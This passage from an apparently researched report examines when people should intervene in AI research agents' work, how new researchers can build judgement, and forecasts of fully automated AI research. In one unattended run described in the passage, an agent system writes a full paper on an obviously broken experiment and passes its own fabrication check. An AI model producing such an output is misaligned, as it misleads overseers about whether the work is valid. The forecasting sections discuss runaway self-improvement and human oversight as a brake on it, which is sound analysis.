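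| Human and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
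| The better of the two, creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI alone was better than the person alone, adding the person usually made the results worse. In over 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision.

In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, human intervention made the results worse on one task and better on another, though the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. By the break-even rule, if people overrode the AI on one review in five, they were right on only 40% of those. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice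 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

If that carries over to AI research, experts should intervene only where they are still ahead. But a company often can't tell whether its experts or the AI will do better until the work is done. The participants were also mostly people such as crowdworkers, students and doctors, and the analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI system can't do alone.

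The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that coding agents run on. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

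The second number comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few studies tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Strikingly, though, the loss hasn't gone away with much better AI. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, which is at least consistent with leaving agents alone on their part. But only three experiments in the first analysis had divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

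Others think these studies make people look worse than they are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right, so they could not learn when to overrule the AI.

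People got that feedback in only ten of the 74 papers. With feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

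AI researchers work with the same agents every day, so they have far more practice than the people in these experiments. But they seldom find out what would have happened if they had let the agent carry on. A researcher who overrules an agent's choice of filter sees how their own filter performs, but not how the agent's would have. For small trials, a company could fix this cheaply by occasionally running both the researcher's choice and the agent's.

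### Rejected advice and the lesson of chess

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can match it by following its advice every time. The people judging hotel reviews could have scored 73% that way, but they scored 69% because they rejected good advice more often than they caught bad advice. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when a person is less accurate than the AI, it is unclear why the person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

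One cause of harmful intervention seems to be seeing an algorithm make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015 as "Algorithm Aversion", Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make some errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. People forgave the same mistakes more readily in a human. A researcher who sees an agent make a silly mistake may likewise keep overruling it, including on decisions where it is more reliable than they are.

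The opposite error, relying too much on the AI, is also common. Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies in which people treated the AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stopped looking for more information. Telling researchers to trust agents more would therefore help some of them and harm others.

A similar question arose in chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterward, a person with a chess program could still beat the program alone. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' process. They knew how to make their programs examine a position deeply and which program to trust when the results differed.

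Chess programs have since become so much stronger that a grandmaster who overrules one on instinct will usually make the position worse. People can still use them in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, but nearly all games at the top level now end in draws, so a person can add little.

The amateurs' success is encouraging for researchers who manage agents well, but the later history shows that the same habits can stop helping. Chess has a fixed goal and everyone agrees who won, whereas a researcher is often still working out what would count as success. The comparison therefore fits tuning a filter against a known score much better than it fits deciding what the company should study.

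### Should people tell agents how to work?

The meta-analyses are about people who overrule AI on single decisions. In AI research, people more often intervene in advance by prescribing how an agent should work. A few projects have compared this with letting the agent decide how to work.

While building their weak-to-strong project, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow. Each agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyze the results and start again. This is roughly the textbook procedure, but the agents did worse with it than with no workflow. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents without a workflow first tested it with a small experiment. Agents following the fixed steps went from planning to a full training run without this step.

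In the filter example, a free agent might first read 50 forum threads to check whether their maths is correct, while an agent on the fixed workflow would find out only after training two models.

Committing the agents to specific ideas in advance also produced much worse results than giving them vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents free to choose their own would have dropped the failures sooner. Claude wrote those ideas, so the result is better evidence about early commitment than about human judgement. Both findings come from logs of the project's development, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

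In Anthropic's later project, starting from human researchers' ideas neither improved nor worsened the agents' results, perhaps because of the instructions the agents received. Chen and colleagues told each agent to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but let it switch approaches if another clearly worked better after it had given the idea a fair try. A bad idea therefore used up only a few of the run's attempts.

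Many people who build agents prescribe more than that. They surround a model with a scaffold, which is the set of instructions, tools and steps that it works within. *ReCreate* (2026) argues that scaffolds designed by people limit what a model can do. In its comparison, a model solved 147 issues with the best scaffold, but it solved 184 with at least one of the scaffolds, so the best one missed 37 issues that the model could solve. That gap probably overstates the harm. A model sometimes fails a problem and then solves it on a second try with the same scaffold, so several attempts with the best scaffold would have solved more than 147.

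In other tests, more structure helped. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which covers work much like the filter example, a model produced only plans with a weak scaffold, but with a strong one it produced valid rules for selecting data. The paper treats this as a tradeoff, because an agent that follows a detailed script shows that it can carry out a method but not that it could have found one.

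The same help can also improve one agent and harm another. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that advice on tuning settings raised the scores of the agent AIDE in seven of nine data-science competitions. The gains came mostly where AIDE had been doing poorly, and the advice made little difference where it was already strong. A change to the agents' control loop that helped AIDE could make another agent, ML-Master, worse. A workflow written for an older model may therefore worsen a newer model's results, and the only way to know is to run the newer model without it.

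### When detailed direction helps

The clearest evidence for detailed human direction comes from Meta. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for testing other research agents. A useful benchmark has to be hard, because one that every model passes can't show which model is better. It also has to be fair, so an AI judge rejected versions with impossible tasks or leaked answers.

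One of the benchmarks tested whether a model could tell if an author's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. When a person gave the agent one sentence about what to build, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. When the person wrote a detailed specification and picked the source material, the score fell to 65.9, which means the benchmark was much harder. On a second benchmark, about recognizing dead-end research ideas, the score fell from 90.7 to 84.4. With no direction, the agent chose its own subject and built a benchmark on which Claude scored 98.

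Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the source material. The same model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, was both the agent and the judge. But the gap was large, and it appeared with several other models too.

Wen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve and could learn from it which ideas worked, so their finding only looks like the opposite of this one. Nobody can fully score whether a benchmark measures something worth knowing. The person at Meta supplied a judgement that the agent couldn't get from its own experiments, while the fixed workflow at Anthropic replaced judgements the agents were already making well.

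*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares different amounts of human intervention in a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. The researchers ran the system on ten machine learning topics in seven modes, scored each paper from 1 to 10, and accepted those that got at least 5.

| Mode | When people step in | Valid papers | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
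| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Gate-Only | At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Only before the experiment | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Only after the experiment | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| CoPilot | At six important decisions | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | At the end of every phase | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | At every stage | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or constant supervision. They attribute the difference to where people spent their effort, since approving unimportant stages adds noise and no information. That fits the argument about attention, but the evidence is weak. CoPilot's 87.5% acceptance rate comes from seven accepted papers, compared with five for Step-by-Step, and a different ten topics could easily have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues also give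 two inconsistent counts of the interventions, 6 or 19 for CoPilot and 23 or 29 for Step-by-Step.

Even people who approved every stage got better papers than the system produced alone, so with this system, too little intervention hurt the results more than too much. The system ran on GPT-5.3-codex, which is well behind the best current models.

### What happens when nobody looks

In one of Liu and colleagues' unattended runs, the system had to compare eight methods for a study of how to choose between models when there is little data. All eight gave identical results, with a bias of exactly zero, so the experiment was almost certainly broken. The system wrote a complete paper anyway, and the paper passed its automatic check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In the CoPilot run, a person asked the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and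 the finished paper included a real comparison.

*Pando* (2026), a study of methods for looking inside AI models, includes a record of everything people told a research agent over 25.5 hours. None of the 22 messages pointed the agent toward any of its nine breakthroughs. When people urged it to try a technique it had already considered and put aside, the test showed that the agent had been right to do so.

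But two of the interventions were very valuable. After almost four hours of minor adjustments, someone told the agent to try radical approaches, and it came up with a new one by itself. Someone also noticed that the chips were mostly idle and rewrote the testing code, which made it five times faster. Both interventions only required looking at how the work was going, not knowing more than the agent about the research problem.

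Researchers on two other projects intervened in runs that had stalled. Li and colleagues copied a run that had produced five rounds of easy benchmarks and gave one copy three instructions, including one to use complete files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the benchmark from the copy with instructions and 88.1 on the benchmark from the other. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an expert's advice raised a stuck system's score on a maths competition from 23.33% to 26.67% in under two hours, while the original run made no more progress in its 12-hour budget. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to one more correct answer.

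*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, reports that research agents often have operational trouble that requires human "babysitting". A person with inside knowledge of the company remained responsible for watching and stopping the agents. The paper adds that newer agents may not need this.

How often someone should look depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose each check holds up the work for c hours, the agent goes wrong once every m hours on average, and a check always reveals the mistake but everything done since then is wasted. If T is the number of hours between checks, the share of time lost is roughly

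c/T + T/(2m),

which is smallest when T = √(2cm). Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress.

If a check takes 15 minutes and the agent goes wrong once every 50 hours, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 0.25 × 50), or five hours, and about 10% of the time is lost. Checking every hour would lose 26%, nearly all of it to the checks, while checking every 20 hours would lose about 21%, nearly all of it to work on the wrong thing. An agent that goes wrong a quarter as often needs checking half as often, so people should check less often as agents improve, but the frequency of checks should fall more slowly than the error rate.

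In practice, checks miss things, which is a reason to make them more thorough but not necessarily more frequent. Looking at an agent's work is also different from overruling it. A researcher who reads the agent's latest results and changes nothing loses 15 minutes at most.

Some checks would be worth making even if the agent never made a mistake. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that in some tasks people only work out what they want by reacting to what they get. A researcher might ask for a filter that raises maths scores, read some of the new model's answers, and find that they are correct but impossible to follow. The researcher realizes only then that they wanted a model that can explain maths. The break-even rule doesn't cover this case, because the agent did exactly what it was told. If the researcher doesn't read the answers until five days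 in, the agent will have spent most of that time improving the wrong score.

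## How will new researchers acquire judgement?

New researchers can probably still acquire judgement while agents do their coding, but only if they keep doing some of the thinking themselves. In short experiments, people who hand a task to AI often learn less from the task. Nobody has yet followed new AI researchers for long enough to see whether those who delegate to AI also develop less research taste.

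Today's senior researchers learned much of their judgement by building experiments and finding out why they failed. Suppose a newcomer in 2020 tested the forum-thread filter and spent a week discovering that the grading script rejected every answer written as a fraction. That work did little to improve the filter, but it taught the newcomer to suspect the grading whenever a score looked too low. An agent might now fix that script in ten minutes without the newcomer hearing about it. Newcomers also learned by asking colleagues for help, but fewer researchers at OpenAI now bring broken experiments to office hours.

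*Agents That Teach* (2026) calls this kind of learning incidental, because people pick it up while working on something else, and argues that it won't return unless someone designs it back into the work. Kong and colleagues apply the worry to research, suggesting that a junior researcher who delegates planning experiments may never learn what makes evidence decisive. Both claims rest on argument, and the experiments so far have tested simpler skills.

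### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The best-known test is a randomized trial from Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It involved 52 programmers, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, with instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

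People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The assistant didn't clearly save time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

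The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median person with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people the concepts in the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the gap, but they didn't test it separately.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

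| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
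| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. People who pasted the assistant's code scored about the same as those who typed it out themselves, so thinking seems to matter more than typing. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

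The trial lasted about an hour and tested knowledge of one library, Trio, which is much narrower than judgement. A researcher whose agents write all the Trio code may not need to know the library. The debugging result is more worrying, because people who supervise agents still have to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Do other studies agree?

In the closest follow-up, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent group did the task faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to extend their website without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, despite starting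 from better code.

Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the comprehension questions, and those who accepted changes automatically scored 62%. The first group also knew more about web development beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Students who used the agent recognized that they understood less, but they still preferred it. A new researcher with a deadline would probably choose the agent too.

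In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on a coding assessment, and students who didn't scored 69%. Immediately afterward, 48% of the ChatGPT group could recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. The ChatGPT group also did worse on a broader retention quiz, both then and two days later. Forgetting why a line of code is there might matter more than forgetting the line itself, which an agent can look up.

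Other results are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program and found no clear effect on exam results (g = 0.14, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.47). The results depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam, so some of the apparent learning was probably AI help during the exam.

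*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials in which AI help sometimes improved learning and sometimes harmed it. In one trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. Another trial gave about a thousand high-school students AI help with maths practice. An ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

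The maths trial is better evidence than the table above that the way people use AI matters. The researchers randomly assigned students to get hints or answers, so keen students couldn't choose the better version.

### Can more experiments make up for less practice?

People who expect agents to help newcomers can point out that these studies kept the number of tasks fixed. In research, faster experiments mean more of them. Suppose a small experiment used to take a newcomer three weeks, mostly coding and debugging, and now takes three days. The newcomer can finish about 80 a year instead of 16. They would learn more over the year as long as they learned more than a fifth as much from each experiment as before. If they learned a quarter as much, the yearly total would rise by 25%.

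Whether newcomers reach that point probably depends on the skill. A newcomer who reads the results of 80 filter experiments will see many more examples of which changes help, and may learn nearly as much from each as before. But if the agent silently repairs every faulty grading script, they will learn nothing about such faults, however many experiments they run. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people with AI would have had to do about three times as many tasks to encounter as many errors as people without it.

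Agents also can't speed up all the feedback newcomers learn from. Newcomers still have to wait for chips, and it takes months to find out whether a gain in a small model carries over to a large one. They should therefore learn more from quick experiments about designing small trials than about deciding which results deserve a large trial.

It also matters whether the newcomer thought about the answer first. Someone who asks an agent for 40 runs and reads the summary may not have formed an expectation that the results could contradict. Fan cites research on "desirable difficulties", which found that learning often lasts longer when practice requires effort, such as recalling an answer or correcting a mistake.

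The longest record of practice with AI comes from competitive programming, where *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Two people can submit equally good work with AI but develop different skills, depending on whether they use it to replace practice or to support it. Signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill only among users who replaced practice with it. Yao didn't assign users to either group, and contest problems have known answers, so the study is only weak evidence about research.

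To settle the argument, a trial would have to follow new researchers for months. One group could use agents freely, a second could write and debug some experiments by hand, and a third could use agents but have to predict and explain every result. All three groups would then work on unfamiliar problems without AI advice, choosing experiments on a fixed compute budget and looking for planted faults. TasteVal's format would suit the task of choosing experiments, because the same agent writes everyone's code.

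If the free users chose better experiments and found as many faults, the case for more attempts would be strong. If they chose better experiments but missed the faults, each side would be right about a different skill. Fan proposes a similar research programme for AI use in general, varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own attempt.

Such a trial would need many people. As a rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if each group has 16/d² people, where d is the effect size, on much the same scale as g. Shen and Tamkin found an effect of 0.74, which would require about 29 people per group. An effect half that size would require about 117 per group, or 351 across all three, so companies might have to run the trial together or recruit doctoral students.

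### Who gets hired to learn?

Newcomers can only learn on the job if someone hires them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff.

Anthropic may still have more juniors than before. The company tripled in size in a year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. If its technical staff also tripled, then for every 100 people it had, 21 of them junior, it now has 300, 42 of them junior. But unless its total technical hiring has more than tripled, it now hires fewer juniors each year.

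The figures cover all technical departments, so they include many software engineers who do no research. The evidence closest to research is an internal survey from April 2026. About a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, compared with a fifth of software engineering managers. 华尔街见闻 also reports that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. This fits Anthropic's view that AI caused the shift, but a company growing this fast might want experienced people anyway.

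Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. Anthropic sells the agents that supposedly do the juniors' work, and The Guardian reported at the time that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November.

Hiring managers at Anthropic put more weight on autonomy and judgement than they used to, and less on technical expertise and implementation. They are asking new hires to arrive with skills that earlier hires developed on the job.

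Much less public evidence exists about pay, and most of it concerns a few stars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a small number of leaders could expect such offers. These offers may also pay for knowledge of a rival's methods, and they don't show what a new researcher earns.

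The evidence about programmers in general is broader, but we can infer little from it about research jobs. *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about hiring junior engineers, cites Stanford research showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022. Stan (2026), in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, reports that startups built around AI do 15% less entry-level hiring than comparable firms. But TechInformed reports that a working paper by Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and only tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Employment of young developers also began falling before agents could do much of their work, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

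Interviews for software jobs are changing too. One team at Anthropic has stopped giving coding interviews, though this is not company policy. Canva, a design software company, replaced its round on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI, and Meta replaced one of its two on-site coding rounds. Results from Balepur and colleagues suggest a reason, since students using an agent submitted equally accurate code whether they knew little or a lot about web development. A simple coding task therefore no longer distinguishes the two groups.

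*A proposal* recommends having job candidates question an AI system that plays a customer, then build something with a second AI system, to see which candidates work out what the customer needs. For a research job, an interviewer could give the candidate a finished experiment with a hidden flaw and ask whether they believe the result.

### Practising judgement on purpose

A newcomer can practise by predicting results before seeing them. Before an agent tests the new filter, the newcomer writes down the probability that it will raise the maths score by more than scores normally vary between runs, and a sentence explaining why. Afterwards they calculate the prediction's Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the probability they wrote down and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who says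 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16, while someone who says 95% but is right only 60% of the time averages 0.36.

A prediction can come true by luck, so a newcomer who has written down the reason for it can investigate whether that reason was right, even if the score went up.

There is little direct evidence that predicting experiments' results improves research taste. But it seems possible to learn something from past results, since training on them raised an AI model's accuracy at predicting which of two research ideas had worked from roughly chance to 77%. The model learned from 6,000 pairs of ideas, though, and a person who makes five predictions a week would need about 23 years to make that many. Newcomers could practise faster on old experiments whose results they haven't seen.

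Companies already have material for teaching judgement. Anthropic has collected moments from its researchers' sessions when the next step turned out well or badly, and used them to test Claude. A newcomer could read the same sessions up to the decision, choose a next step and then find out what happened. Including both good and bad decisions would keep newcomers from learning to assume that the researcher is always wrong.

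The trials suggest that newcomers can also learn more by asking agents for explanations and hints, or by attempting a plan before asking the agent to criticize it. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. Claude Code and ChatGPT have learning modes that explain more as they work, but newcomers have to choose to use them.

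Some debugging by hand is probably worth keeping, at least until a longer trial shows otherwise. If an experiment takes three days with an agent and 15 without, doing one in ten by hand raises the time for ten experiments from 30 days to 42, so the newcomer completes 29% fewer experiments in the same time. The company loses that output immediately, and a competitor may hire the newcomer before the company sees the benefit.

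## How long will people keep an advantage, and what would remain without one?

Published forecasts of when AI could do AI research without people range from 2027 to 2040. Much of the disagreement is about whether every part of research taste will improve as fast as coding did. Some reasons for keeping people in charge don't depend on who is better at research, so they would still apply if people lost their advantage. But people can't use that authority if they don't know what their AI systems are doing.

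### Putting a number on taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now bases many of its forecasts on a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The simulation treats research taste as a multiplier, so a researcher with a taste of 2 gets twice as much progress from the same experiments as one with a taste of 1.

The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5. A researcher at the 90th percentile therefore has a taste of about 1.7.

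AI taste rises with effective compute, which is how much computing a company would need to train an equally good model with today's methods. Effective compute grows when the company uses more chips or its researchers find better algorithms. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies AI taste by roughly the same factor.

AI systems replace the researchers whose research taste is worse than theirs. Suppose the five members of a team have tastes of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2.3, an average of 1.2. An AI system with a taste of 0.8 replaces the two weakest, which raises the average only to 1.28. At a taste of 2, it replaces everyone but the best, and the average is 2.06. At 4, it replaces all five, and after that the team's average taste rises as fast as the AI's.

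The human range of taste is narrow, since going from the median (1) to the best in a thousand (3.7) takes less than two doublings. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. An AI system whose taste grew at that rate would cover the human range in under six months. At the earlier rate of 14 months per doubling, it would need more than two years.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are doubtful. A survey of 12 people roughly supports the shape of the curve among human researchers, but nobody knows whether the curve keeps that shape far above human level. A simple average probably undervalues the best researchers, who set the direction for many others. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a person and an AI system choose better together than either does alone, which could preserve a role for people who have fallen behind AI.

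### When better taste speeds up its own growth

Better AI taste helps a company find better algorithms. These raise effective compute, which improves AI taste further. But each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last, which works against this loop.

Suppose each doubling of the algorithms' efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also multiplies AI taste by 1.6, then each takes 1.5/1.6, or about 94%, as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes a little over three. If each doubling multiplies taste by only 1.4, each takes about 7% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about 11 months.

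The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity. Better taste keeps speeding up progress, without extra chips or coders, until progress approaches physical limits. Whether this happens depends on a small difference in how fast taste grows, and until recently forecasters had to guess that rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess with TasteVal's measured rate. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, starting from the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had published in August 2026. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.

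| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index that doubles AI taste | About 8 points | 4.6 points |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. It needs four assumptions:

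- Taste keeps doubling with every 4.6 points on the index for as long as the simulation runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.
- Taste grows as fast in a company's research, with thousands of chips and slow, noisy results, as it does on one chip with quick scores.
- Kokotajlo's other settings are right.

The measured rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the earlier figure of 8, so the true rate could be close enough to 8 to leave the forecast almost unchanged. The rate could also change again, since taste doubled only once every 15.7 points before December 2025.

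The assumption about unmeasured skills seems the weakest, because even the skills that Jaffe and Sherburn measured improve at different speeds. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that chance variation allows. If the trend continues, models will not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. If models get better at choosing problems at a similar pace, people could keep an advantage there for years after losing it elsewhere.

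Jaffe and Sherburn also tried an economic model of AI that improves itself. If AI runs the whole lab, progress sustains itself under most of the model's plausible settings. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Human researchers could therefore slow a runaway process just by remaining part of it, which some people would consider a reason to keep them.

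### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes

The best-known measure of progress toward full automation is METR's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working month in September 2027 and a working year in the autumn of 2028.

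*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The current rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens if those estimates are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

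Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for today's models, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the length of longer tasks.

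Agents do much worse on the work that companies give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

The gap is far larger if the agent has to succeed four times out of five. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with a projection that frontier models should manage 26.7-hour tasks at that reliability. The projection is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections had implied.

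Part of the gap Naam describes comes from the choice of comparison. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from benchmark scores, and METR found about the same length in November, but at the easier standard of succeeding half the time. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Still, an agent that is reliable for only 12 minutes at a time leaves people plenty to do, and the internal data reflects real research better than METR's tasks do.

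### Dates from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project gives the shortest timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

People could still be useful when that milestone arrives. A company might prefer AI alone to people alone but do better with both. Similarly, a company that would sooner give up its engineers than its coding agents today might still want to keep both.

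The group's forecasts have moved a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

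METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive simulation had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

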